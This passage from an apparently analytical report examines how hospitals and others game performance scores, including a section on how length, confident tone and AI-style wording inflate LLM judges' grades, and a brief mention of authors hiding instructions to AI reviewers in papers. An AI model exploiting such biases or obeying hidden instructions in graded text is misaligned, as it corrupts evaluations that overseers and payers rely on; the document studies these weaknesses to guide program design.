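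In the model, whoever changes a feature bears the burden of changing it. Here, the doctor and the transplant center gain priority for their patient, while the patient bears the risk of the device. Balloon pumps can reduce blood flow to the abdominal organs, and longer use is associated with bleeding. A false code in a record doesn't directly cause that kind of harm. So although physical treatments are harder to fake than diagnoses, a program owner should not assume they are safe from gaming.

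Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge a more charitable explanation for the rise in pump use. The tiers are crude, and when an experienced doctor sees that a patient is more urgent than the rule allows, giving that patient a pump may correct a bad rule. The rise isn't enough to establish how often this happened, because it comes from a before-and-after comparison and there were legitimate medical reasons to use the pumps. Still, its size and timing make it hard to believe that priority played no part. Doctors already have to justify a device with measurements of the patient's condition, but Anagnostides and colleagues think this requirement leaves too much room for choice.

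Officials are considering a continuous score for allocating donor hearts, as the United States already uses for lungs. It would add up several weighted factors and remove the jumps between tiers, where a small change in treatment can greatly raise a patient's priority. But the gain from changing any single factor would still depend on its weight and on how easily doctors could change it. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend models that rely less on device use and on waiting time, which centers can lengthen by listing patients early. Without that restriction, a model trained on past patients could easily keep relying on device use, because it was a sign of real urgency in the past.

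### Would it help to keep the score secret?

If hospitals did not know the weights, they could not target whatever counts most toward the score. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) cites a 2004 proposal to make the assessment of England's National Health Service less predictable. Its advocates compared this to an exam with unseen questions, where the safest approach is to study the whole syllabus.

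Ederer and colleagues work out when hiding the weights reduces gaming. In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier for him, but the employer doesn't. The employer wants effort on both and commits to choosing at random, after the work is done, which task will count more. Suppose a hospital divides 10 units of effort between heart failure and stroke care, and the weights will be 0.8 and 0.2 in an unknown order. If it puts everything into heart failure, it earns either 8 or 2, which averages 5. If it splits the effort evenly, it earns 5 for certain. A hospital that dislikes risk will therefore split its effort, even if heart failure care is slightly easier to improve.

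Random weights work only if the hospital is cautious enough to care about the risk, the payer values balanced effort highly, and the hospital knows something the payer doesn't. Otherwise some published scheme does better, because the payer has to compensate the hospital for the added uncertainty. Large hospital chains and insurers can absorb an unfavorable set of weights more easily than small rural hospitals, so random weights would probably change the behavior of small hospitals most and hurt them most. Uncertainty also discourages uneven effort rather than inflated records. If a hospital's software raises every recorded feature at once, random weights would do little to deter it.

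Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Hardt and colleagues call it "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. A hospital chain or software vendor that sees thousands of scored records is well placed to work out the rules. In Kenya, hiding the standard rule reduced errors, but only among participants who had not yet seen a rule for the same target. A rule designed to account for gaming performed almost as well when public, which weakens the case for secrecy.

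Organ allocation shows another danger of opaque decisions, which is that opacity can protect the organizations that make them. The regional organizations that place donated organs may skip the waiting list if they judge that an organ would otherwise spoil, and outsiders can't easily check that judgment. The share of kidneys placed out of sequence rose from 2 percent in 2020 to 18 percent in 2023, but so did the number of discarded organs, which casts doubt on the stated reason. After federal officials began to scrutinize the practice in 2025, out-of-sequence placements fell from 20 percent in 2024 to 9 percent by early 2026. Hospitals that run their own scoring models could benefit from opacity in the same way.

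Doctors also need to understand a score to respond to it properly. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that clinicians who distrust a black box may fall back on worse practices. They also point out that kidney exchanges use matching algorithms whose details clinicians can't follow, and that extensive testing beforehand helped to win their trust. But trust alone is not enough for a payment score. In the San Diego sepsis trial, physicians received the reasons for each failure, and a payer that kept its rule secret would have to withhold much of that information. Hospitals can now dispute CMS's calculation of their readmission penalties because the formula is public. If CMS hid the weights, a hospital could check its data but not whether its score had been calculated correctly from them.

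## Can wording sway a language model that scores organisations?

The theory of strategic classification starts from a list of weighted features. A language model that grades clinical notes has no such list, so anything in the text can affect the grade, including things unrelated to care, such as length or a confident tone. If some ways of writing reliably earn higher grades, a hospital can profit from them without knowing how the model works.

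### From a document to a grade

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades text. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 health care studies that used one. Someone first writes a rubric, which lists the criteria and may describe what earns each grade. The model then receives the rubric, the document and a request for an answer in a set form, such as a number from 1 to 5, a pass or fail, or a choice between two documents.

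The model then calculates a probability for each possible answer, based on every word it has received, and usually draws one answer at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a plain note has a 30 percent chance of a 3, a 50 percent chance of a 4 and a 20 percent chance of a 5, which averages 3.9. A wordier note about the same visit might have chances of 20, 50 and 30 percent, which averages 4.1, because it contains more of the phrases that tend to appear in good notes. The wordier note will still get a 3 one time in five, so chance can hide the difference on a single reading, but the 0.2-point gap will show in the averages over a thousand notes.

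### Length, tone and style

Length has the most consistent effect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, among answers to the same medical question, doubling the length went with a gain of 0.59 rubric points and 1.31 places in the ranking. In longer medical conversations, the gain reached three places. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that the longer of two article summaries won about 74 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average.

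Longer texts may deserve higher grades because they include more. To separate length from content, *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded some answers with filler and cut others short. All five models could usually tell a complete answer from a shortened one, but three still graded padded answers higher, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. A Claude model graded them slightly lower (−0.12). Because the weakness depends on the model, a program owner can test for it before choosing one.

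The best evidence on clinical documents comes from a German university hospital, where Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, compared six freely downloadable models with panels of clinical experts. Even a model that agreed relatively well with the experts gave a different rating in 57.2 percent of cases. On a five-point scale, it rated summaries of clinical reports 1.31 points too high for succinctness and 0.66 points too high for accuracy, but 0.48 points too low for thoroughness. This pattern fits a preference for longer text. The error on accuracy matters most for a payment score.

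The models also favored AI-written text more than experts did. When experts compared discharge summaries written by a person and by a model, they preferred the person's 84.6 percent of the time, while the LLM judge did so 66.3 percent of the time. All six models showed this tendency, including those that had written none of the summaries, and Pakull and colleagues suspect that they reward surface features typical of AI writing. If scoring models share this tendency, a hospital whose notes come from an ambient scribe could score better than one whose doctors type.

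An uncertain tone can change a model's judgement even when the facts stay the same. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) rewrote clinical cases to sound less certain and kept only those on which most clinicians reached the same verdict as before. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in deciding whether a patient needed a visit fell from 96.0 to 86.6 percent. The test covered triage rather than grading, but a model that grades care also has to read doctors' hedged sentences, so a careful doctor who writes "possible early pneumonia" could score lower than one who writes "pneumonia".

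Rewording does not always have an effect. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested models that summarized hospital stays from patients' records. The summaries stayed about as close to the doctors' own when another model had rephrased some of the notes without changing their content. The researchers then inserted a single diagnosis, worded as a possibility, that the record did not support. When the diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, the main model repeated it in 24.6 percent of summaries, and the error did not show up in measures of overall quality.

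The model almost always kept the word "possible" or a similar qualifier. A clinician also judged that only 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses were unsupported, so the test cases were imperfect. But the model repeated seven of those 14, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. SEP-1's deadlines depend partly on when the notes first mention an infection, so one tentative phrase could change a payment score.

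### When the same text gets two grades

Run-to-run variation comes partly from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose between the same two answers to a question 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts went against the model's own majority. For 28 percent of the questions, more than 20 percent did. It took an average of 11 runs to match the 50-run majority with 95 percent probability.

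Those figures are probably higher than a hospital would see, because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation but did not remove it. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), which tested graders on computer science exams, found that another model gave identical marks on every rerun at temperature zero.

Exam grading is closer to hospital scoring because each document gets its own mark. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 geometry papers four times. Any two runs gave a student the same total 67.5 percent of the time, and totals were within one point out of 40 in 77.2 percent of comparisons, but the class average stayed between 15.09 and 15.18. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) found a range of up to 6.5 points across five gradings of the same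 programming assignment, and the totals of about half of the 23 students would have changed between runs.

A hospital's score is more like a class average than one student's grade, because it averages many patients. If every verdict had a 14 percent chance of being reversed, chance would typically move a pass rate by about 3.5 percentage points with 100 charts and about 1.1 with 1,000. Random variation therefore matters most for small hospitals and for any hospital free to report the best of several runs. An advantage from wording doesn't shrink with more charts, because it pushes every grade in the same direction.

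The way the program owner writes the criteria affects both problems. In Yagubyan's tests, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), which concerns the grading of computer code, broke the rubric into small, self-contained criteria. In the better of two sets, a model gave the same answer in all five runs on 98 percent of the criteria. The paper argues that such consistency also leaves fewer opportunities for gaming. That is plausible, since writing style is less likely to affect the answer to "Was lactate measured within three hours?" than the answer to "Was the care prompt?" But small questions make the measure more like a fixed indicator, and they miss much of what made a general reading of the record attractive.

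### How much do people disagree?

Human graders are inconsistent too. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, pairs of trainee doctors gave the same clinical summaries identical ratings 62 percent of the time. Their average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.19, below the 0.41 that the National Quality Forum treats as a minimum. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, three people rated informed-consent texts, and their agreement ranged from 0.53 to 0.98 depending on the question, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

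On some tasks a model matches the people it would replace. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* compared the median of seven model runs with the median of seven human evaluators on clinical summaries. Agreement was 0.818 on a similar scale, and replacing one of the evaluators with the model did not significantly change the panel's agreement.

Other tasks show a wide gap between model and human judgements. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports an average marking error of 0.185 to 0.197 for a model that graded physics answers without a solution to consult, compared with 0.051 between human markers. Raising the temperature hardly changed the error, so the model's errors were consistent rather than random. Pakull and colleagues found that their models differed most from the experts on texts where the experts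 were unanimous.

Average agreement also doesn't measure how easily wording can influence a model, which matters once money is involved. A model that makes no more mistakes than people do could still be easier to influence. Human reviewers have different habits, so a phrase that impresses one may irritate another. But if a program owner uses one model for every hospital, a phrase that works on one chart will probably work on thousands. Consultants could test phrases against the model cheaply and sell the results.

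### Companies that write for software

Investment firms already use software to judge the tone of the annual and quarterly reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and they may trade on the result. Automated downloads of these reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

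*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) examines 359,819 filings from this period. Companies that expected more automated downloads made their reports easier for software to read. A rise of one standard deviation in expected automated downloads was associated with a rise of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Other downloads had no meaningful relationship with machine readability.

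Companies also changed their tone. In 2011, two researchers published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and it became a standard tool for software that measures sentiment. Until then, use of those words had followed similar trends at companies with many automated readers and companies with few. Afterward, the companies with many automated readers cut back on them, but not in the same way on words from an older general dictionary that analysts had long used. The timing makes it hard to explain the change as a general shift toward cheerful writing. In the version published in 2023, Cao and colleagues report a similar response after the language model BERT became available in 2018.

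Cao and colleagues treat the change in tone as evidence of the problem that strategic classification describes, although a company that avoids a listed word may not be hiding anything, and easier-to-read filings help everyone. The companies were responding to readers who might trade on the text, whereas a hospital would know that its payment depended on the score.

### Essays that scored better with software than with people

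The testing company ETS has used software called e-rater to score essays on the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) examined why its scores differed from human scores for some groups of test takers. According to *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020), e-rater gave essays from mainland China higher scores than expert graders did. These essays did well on length and sophisticated vocabulary, and the students may have been using memorized passages. The Hechinger Report describes a similar pattern on ETS's English test, where human graders easily noticed that some well-structured essays were off topic.

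Ramineni and Williamson found that people seemed to apply conditional rules, while the essay-scoring program e-rater added up weighted features. A person can give an off-topic essay a low score however well it reads, but in a weighted sum, fine vocabulary can make up for being off topic. Thomas and Uminsky note that computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words also scored well on essay software.

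A modern language model can recognize an off-topic essay, so it should not repeat this mistake. ETS's safeguard is still relevant. ETS used e-rater only to check human scores and limited how far the two could differ. Ramineni and Williamson report that this prevented harm to test takers' results, but it still requires a person to read every essay.

### University departments that describe themselves

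British universities offer the closest parallel to hospitals. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) rates their research every several years, and the results of the 2021 round direct about £14 billion in funding, according to *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025). Part of each department's rating, 15 percent in 2021, comes from a statement it writes about its own research environment, including staff, income, facilities and collaborations.

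Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, had a small ChatGPT model grade 1,872 of these statements five times each against the official criteria, and averaged the results. The model's ranking of departments correlated moderately to strongly with the expert panels' ranking in 32 of 34 fields. But its grades were much too generous. Every field averaged above 3.65 out of 4, even though the model was instructed to act as a very strict expert. In clinical medicine it gave the top grade to 23 of 31 departments, while the panel gave it to four, and the two rankings were not significantly related.

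Generous grades would do little harm if the program paid by rank and the ranking were right. But a model that gives nearly everyone the top grade can't separate good from excellent, and small differences in wording may then decide the order. After an earlier round, human panel members reported a similar difficulty in "separating quality in research environment from quality in writing about it".

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched the abstracts of about 99,000 papers submitted to the REF for phrases such as "the first attempt". ChatGPT scored papers with such phrases 0.080 to 0.106 points higher on the four-point scale. Papers that claim to be new may well be more original, so this doesn't show that the phrases raised the scores. Kousha and Thelwall also describe a more direct test, in which other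 researchers rewrote 120 conference papers to make their novelty claims more assertive or more cautious. Five models generally gave the assertive versions higher scores and the cautious ones lower scores, though the effect varied by model.

Kousha and Thelwall warn that authors could add exaggerated claims to gain higher scores, and they want assessors to test regularly whether wording affects scores. Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Kousha and colleagues think it is too early for models to replace experts in scoring environment statements, partly because universities would adapt. They suggest using models to check experts' scores for bias and to give departments feedback on drafts. This feedback can help improve a statement, but if a similar model later did the official scoring, departments could keep revising until the grade rose.

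Universities have begun adapting, although expert panels still decide the ratings. The University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector* describes a study of 16 institutions, some of which used generative AI to gather evidence of their impact, help write about it, or review and score research. *Generative AI and the REF*, from the higher education think tank HEPI, says too much of this happens "under the radar". The London School of Economics' *Use of AI in REF preparations* says staff may use AI for first drafts of environment narratives if people then check and edit them. Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* reports that three-quarters of almost 400 university staff surveyed strongly opposed letting the panels use AI to assess research.

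### Checking a note against the rest of the record

The best argument for a model that reads text is that it can test whether a claim is true, whereas a checkbox records only that someone ticked it. Suppose a doctor passes SEP-1's fluid step by citing heart failure. A model with access to the whole record could look for earlier heart failure diagnoses, a heart scan and the patient's regular drugs. It could also compare the times of the entry and the fluid order to see whether the doctor recorded the reason before or after the decision. Human auditors can do this too, but they have time for only a small sample of records.

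*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three commercial ambient scribes, two of which produced notes describing a physical examination after a telephone consultation. A measure that counted documented examinations would have given credit for those visits. A model that also had a record that the visit took place by phone could have rejected the claim.

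Models can do parts of this work well. Pakull and colleagues cite a study in which a model checking individual statements agreed with clinicians 93.2 percent of the time, while the best agreement between clinicians was 88.5 percent. In the SEP-1 pilot, the software also caught a sign of organ failure that human reviewers had missed.

A model's ability to check a record depends on the information it receives. In *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, three models rated most qualities of clinical notes, including accuracy, without a reference. Those ratings reflected plausibility and language rather than clinical truth, a limitation stated in the paper. In the physics study, giving the model a correct solution cut its average error from about 0.19 to 0.11, and giving it a false one raised the error to about 0.36. Orders and test results would likewise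 help a scoring model only if they were accurate.

Models are much worse at noticing missing facts in a note than added or altered ones. Fox and colleagues tested eight LLM judge designs on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and gave the judges the transcript of the consultation. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs. When a fact was missing, they did so in 50 to 63 percent, and guessing would give 50. Rewording the instructions or combining several votes did not produce usable detection of omissions. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so this seems to be a weakness of models rather than of reviewing in general.

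The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two versions found 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of complete ones. If 100 notes in 1,000 had a serious omission, that version would flag about 37 of them along with 56 complete notes, so more than half of the notes an auditor read would be complete.

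These results suggest that cross-checking would be much more likely to catch a hospital that adds an examination or a diagnosis to its notes than one that leaves out a complication. Omissions would be easier to catch if the model went through the test results and orders and checked whether the note accounts for each. No published study appears to have tested either case with real payment at stake, for instance by giving a model charts that hospitals had inflated and counting how many it caught.

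## Would AI scoring make patient selection better or worse?

A model can check a note against the rest of a patient's record only if the hospital took the patient, so it has no record to check for people the hospital turned away or steered elsewhere. AI scoring will therefore affect patient selection mainly by changing how much providers gain from it, which depends on the gap between a patient's true risk and the risk the formula assigns. AI could narrow that gap, but it could also help providers find the patients for whom it exists.

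### Better prediction on both sides

Medicare has paid private insurers too much for healthy people and too little for people with several chronic illnesses, which gives insurers, and the doctors they pay, an incentive to avoid complicated patients. According to *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025), a model that predicts costs more accurately should weaken that incentive. It might even make very sick patients attractive, because their care leaves more room for savings.

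The opposing argument is that insurers and hospitals can buy prediction tools too. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) predicts that large general-purpose models will let insurers use information they already hold to set prices. An insurer that can tell which houses have sound roofs, for example, can offer their owners lower premiums and leave its competitors with the rest. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) likewise argues that more accurate risk estimates let health insurers divide their customers more finely, until people with complex conditions share a small pool whose premiums they can't afford.

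Neither argument is based on measurements. The more pessimistic one also needs adjusting for Medicare Advantage, where an insurer must accept every applicant in its area on the same terms. The insurer can still influence who applies through its advertising, extra benefits and choice of doctors.

### When Medicare improved its formula

A 2004 change in how Medicare pays private insurers lets us test the hopeful argument. Before then, Medicare based payments mostly on facts such as a member's age and sex, which explained about 1 percent of the variation in people's costs. The new formula added about 70 categories of disease and explained 11 percent. *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014) examined who joined private plans before and after the change.

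They explain what they expected with an example of three people: one healthy, one with cancer in remission and one having chemotherapy. An insurer can spend money to attract a particular kind of member, or take whoever comes and break even. The last two rows of the table extend the example to a formula that also distinguishes remission from chemotherapy.

| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Cancer, on chemotherapy |
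|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cost of attracting this person | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Payment: same for everyone | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Insurer's profit | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Payment: by diagnosis | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Insurer's profit | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |
| Payment: by diagnosis and stage | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Insurer's profit | −1 | −2 | −2 |

When Medicare pays the same amount for everyone, the insurer looks for healthy people, and Medicare pays 3 more than their care costs. When payment depends on the diagnosis, the insurer looks for people in remission, and Medicare overpays by 3.5, so the better formula makes the overpayment slightly larger. Only the third formula removes the profit from choosing whom to enroll.

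The second result depends on how much costs vary among people with the same diagnosis. If the two cancer patients cost 7 and 12, the overpayment falls to 2.5, and the new formula helps. In real data, costs vary more among sicker people. Brown and colleagues calculate that Medicare could overpay by at most $3,500 for someone with a risk score of 0.5, because care can't cost less than zero. As Thomas Scully, who ran CMS from 2001 to 2003, said, "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000." Brown and colleagues also calculate that, among people with a score of 5, an insurer that avoided only the costliest tenth would receive over $9,000 more per person than their care cost.

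The survey and claims data, which cover 1994 to 2006, fit the theory. Before the change, people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan had risk scores 0.305 lower than those who stayed, on a scale where the average is about 1. Afterward the difference shrank by about a third, so insurers were avoiding recorded illness less. But the cost of the people who moved, relative to what their scores predicted, fell by about $1,200 a year. Their total costs were about as far below average as before.

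Brown and colleagues also found signs of how this happened. One of the new categories combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After 2004, women in this category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not. The plans' sickest members were also less satisfied and more likely to return to traditional Medicare. This doesn't prove that insurers targeted anyone, since members choose their own plans, but earlier research had found that the plans aimed their advertisements at healthy people.

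Brown and colleagues use death rates as a stand-in for costs and estimate that selection raised the overpayment by $317 a year per member. They warn that other versions of the calculation have large margins of error, so the safer conclusion is that overpayments did not fall.

There are two reasons to doubt that a better formula would always fail in this way. Medicare phased the new one in, so it determined only 30 percent of the risk score in 2004 and 75 percent in 2006, the last year of the study. Later evidence is mixed. MedPAC found about as much selection within risk scores in 2007 and 2008, while McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse found that selection had declined. Brown and colleagues suggest that Medicare was by then paying insurers so generously that they had less need to select enrollees. The formula may also have worked better once it applied in full. Even so, MedPAC's estimate that favorable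 selection will cost $57 billion in 2026 suggests that two decades of risk adjustment have not solved the problem.

Brown and colleagues cite research estimating that insurers can predict 20 to 25 percent or more of the variation in costs, about twice what Medicare's formula explained. If AI raised Medicare's share to 20 percent and the insurers' to 35, both would predict costs better, but the gap between them would widen. Insurers can also act on facts that Medicare leaves out of its formula, such as ethnicity and income, by choosing where and how to advertise.

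A richer model could also learn from a distorted sample, because Medicare calibrates its formula only on people in traditional Medicare. If five cancer patients in remission cost 6 each and five on chemotherapy cost 13 each, the average is 9.5. If two of those in remission join a private plan, the average for the remaining eight rises to about 10.4. A recalculated formula would then pay the plan about 10.4 for each patient who costs 6. More data of the same kind would not correct this unless the model could tell patients in remission from those on chemotherapy.

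### Doctors who found the cheaper patients

Unlike insurers, who choose among people they have mostly never met, doctors know their patients. *How Do Doctors Respond to Incentives?* (Alexander, 2020) shows how doctors used that knowledge when hospitals in New Jersey paid them to cut costs.

The program began at 12 hospitals in 2009 and grew to 23 in 2013. A doctor earned a bonus for each Medicare patient admitted to a participating hospital whose stay cost less than a benchmark. The benchmark depended on the diagnosis and, to adjust for risk, on four levels of severity. The largest possible bonus averaged $444 for a medical patient and $702 for a surgical one. Many of the doctors worked at both participating and non-participating hospitals, so Alexander could compare the same doctor's patients at each.

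To measure patients' health independently of the current stay, Alexander combined the illnesses recorded at their earlier hospital visits into a standard index, where higher means sicker. Among medical patients, the index fell by 0.09 at participating hospitals, from an average of 2.67. The change is small, but research across seven countries links a difference that size to 3 to 6 percent fewer deaths in hospital. Severity levels did not rise, so doctors do not seem to have upcoded, and they had instead picked out the healthier patients within each level.

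They did so in two ways:

- They admitted healthier people. The index also fell among patients who arrived through the emergency room, whom a doctor can't send to a different hospital.
- They chose where to admit. The index fell among patients with planned admissions for conditions that nearly always require a hospital stay, although this estimate is less precise.

The mix of surgical patients changed little, perhaps because surgeons have less freedom over whom to admit. After Alexander accounted for patients' health, the bonuses had no detectable effect on costs, length of stay or the use of scans, so doctors had earned them by choosing patients rather than by treating them more economically.

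An early official evaluation nevertheless credited the program with cutting costs by 8 percent per admission, and this apparent success led to the expansion. The evaluation had compared participating hospitals before and after the program began. When Alexander repeated that comparison for medical patients, costs seemed to fall by $420 a stay. Adding other hospitals as a comparison group and adjusting for patients' health changed the estimate to an increase of $588, which could be due to chance. An AI-scored measure could mislead a program owner in the same way if its risk adjustment missed what doctors knew about their patients.

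Part of the study supports the hopeful argument, although the study is often used as a warning against risk adjustment. Alexander detected the selection with patients' earlier hospital records. A formula that used those records would have lowered the benchmark for the healthier patients and removed some of the gain from choosing them. The study can't show how much doctors knew beyond the records, and therefore how much a better model would have left for them to exploit. Other evidence on whether doctors select patients is mixed. Alexander cites work by Kolstad, who found little sign that surgeons selected patients in response to published death rates.

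These doctors had no prediction software. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured providers or insurers using prediction models to choose patients, though one may exist, so for now the claim that AI will increase selection rests on reasoning. Ercole (2026) argues in *Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI* that software which merely saves effort seldom changes which action is most worthwhile, unless it saves much more on one action than on another. Software that ranked patients by expected profit would be such an exception, since it would make choosing patients easier without making good care easier. In the three-person example, the insurer gains 3.5 on the patient in remission, before the cost of finding him. The insurer won't look for him if that costs 4, but will if software cuts the cost to 2.

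### Pressure migration

Selection may also increase through pressure migration, in which a program owner's rule blocks one way of gaming and the same incentive leads hospitals to another. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in Medi-Sim, a computer simulation of a hospital.

An administrator in the simulation sets the rules on pay, bonuses, capacity and audits. Care teams can then respond in five ways:

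- coding, by reporting a better-paid diagnosis than the patient has;
- selection, by accepting some kinds of patient and rejecting others;
- delay, by making unprofitable patients wait;
- effort, by treating patients more or less intensively;
- triage, by deciding who gets a scarce resource such as a bed.

All five feed into one payoff:

team's payoff = α × (revenue − cost) + β × patients' health + bonus − strain from overwork

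Here α is how much the team cares about money and β is how much it cares about health. With α at 0.8 and β at 0.2, teams rejected 18.2 percent of complex patients and no simple ones. With the values swapped, they rejected 2.6 percent of complex patients, but the hospital nearly ran out of money.

Wang and colleagues then raised the chance of an audit. With α and β equal, the upcoding rate fell from 0.636 to 0.001, but selection of easy patients more than doubled, even though no rule about admissions had changed.

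Strict audits can lead a hospital to turn away complex patients, as a hypothetical example shows. A simple patient costs 5 to treat, and the hospital receives 6 if it codes honestly or 8 if it upcodes. A complex patient costs 13 and brings in 11 if coded honestly or 14 if upcoded. Without audits, the hospital upcodes both patients, makes 3 on the simple one and 1 on the complex one, and treats both. Under strict audits it codes honestly and stops being overpaid, but it would lose 2 on the complex patient, so it treats only the simple one, for a profit of 1. If the honest payment for the complex patient had been 13.5, the hospital would have kept her. Audits therefore harm access most where the honest payment is too low, which is a good reason to improve risk adjustment before tightening audits.

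Teams can also postpone complex patients, which is less visible than rejecting them. Teams that weighted money and health equally rejected fewer complex patients than profit-driven teams did, but they postponed 29 percent of complex patients and only 1 percent of simple ones. The teams' measured performance, which counted costs and waiting against them, was negatively correlated with patients' true health (−0.659). Larger bonuses made this mismatch worse, with a correlation of −0.447 without a bonus pool and −0.839 with the largest pool.

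Migration was avoidable in the simulation. Wang and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the rules and keep the versions that scored best on a mixture of money, reputation and safety. Compared with a profit-seeking set of rules, the best version eliminated upcoding, cut rejections from 6.8 to 3.3 percent and kept about three-quarters of the funds. But the search could also change the simulated staff's motives, which a real program owner can't do with its doctors. It could edit the formula the staff used to choose codes, and it ended with a penalty so large that they stopped upcoding.

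Wang and colleagues wrote the rules that the simulated providers follow and did not fit them to any real hospital. They checked that the simulation's results moved in the same direction as nine known findings, such as more upcoding when diagnoses pay more, but not that the effects were the same size. The doubling of patient selection therefore shows that stronger audits can increase selection, but not how often they do or by how much.

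Some real evidence is consistent with this. In Medicare Advantage, the gap in recorded illness narrowed by about a third after 2004, but people who joined private plans cost less than before relative to their recorded illness. Dialysis facilities lost patients who failed a standard, even though the facilities could have lengthened those patients' sessions. An AI scorer that cross-checked every diagnosis would be much like a stricter audit of coding. If it worked, hospitals that had relied on generous coding to cover the cost of complex patients would have more reason to avoid those patients.

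### When a model learns from worse care

If hospitals gave a group of patients worse care in the past, more of those patients returned to the hospital or died, and a model trained on their records will use the higher rate as its baseline. The National Quality Forum warned about this bias. How it affects hospitals' incentive to treat the group depends on what the model predicts.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of patients are equally large and equally ill. Hospitals treated the first group well, spending $10,000 a year on each patient, and 15 in 100 were readmitted. They served the second group poorly, spending only $6,500 on each patient, and 25 in 100 were readmitted. A formula that does not account for the difference between the groups predicts 20 readmissions per 100 patients and sets an insurer's payment at $8,250 per patient. A model that has learned the difference predicts 25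 readmissions per 100 for the poorly served group and sets the payment at $6,500. The table shows the results for a hospital or an insurer that serves only that group.

| Poorly served group | Formula ignores the group | Model has learned the group's past |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission ratio if care stays poor | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Readmission ratio if care becomes good | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Insurer's margin per patient if care stays poor | +$1,750 | $0 |
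| Insurer's margin per patient if care becomes good | −$1,750 | −$3,500 |

The lower expectation removes one reason for a hospital to avoid these patients, because poor care now earns an average score. This excuses the poor care, but it also gives hospitals a reason to seek these patients out, since a hospital that treats them well scores even better than before. For the insurer, the lower expectation removes the profit from enrolling these patients and doubles the loss from treating them properly.

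Brown and colleagues report a real case that resembles the insurer's. Hispanic people with a history of heart failure cost about $3,500 a year less than Medicare's payment for them. Their lower costs may reflect better health, less access to care or both. A model that learned this pattern would make Medicare's payments more accurate and end the incentive to recruit these patients. But if these patients cost less because they get too little care, the model would also cut the money available to improve their care.

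A committee can leave a patient's ethnicity or neighborhood out of a formula, but it is harder to keep that information from a model that reads whole records. The model might pick it up from a note about an interpreter or a string of missed appointments. I know of no study that has measured this effect in a score used to set hospital payments.

The National Quality Forum wants developers to describe the data behind a model and program owners to check it regularly for bias. An accuracy test alone would not detect poor care that is built into the model's predictions. If a model expects 25 readmissions in a group and 25 patients return because of poor care, its prediction is exactly right, but the standard now includes that poor care.

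## What makes gaming pay less?

A hospital has reason to game a score when the gain outweighs the effort and the risk of getting caught. Program owners can reduce the gain or increase the effort or risk. Most remedies affect only one or two of the three responses, and cream-skimming is the hardest to deter.

### Who runs the model

A hospital that runs its own scoring model can tune it until the remaining errors favor the hospital, or report the best of several runs. A program owner could stop both by collecting the records and scoring every hospital with one model and one set of instructions.

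In comments to the National Quality Forum, Covered California opposed, for now, letting hospitals replace or modify a measure's AI method. Instead, a hospital that found a more accurate method would submit it to the measure's owner, who could adopt it for everyone. The College of American Pathologists, whose members such measures could score, says that program owners should test AI measures and that CMS should not require them until tests show a benefit. Its main concern is the extra work.

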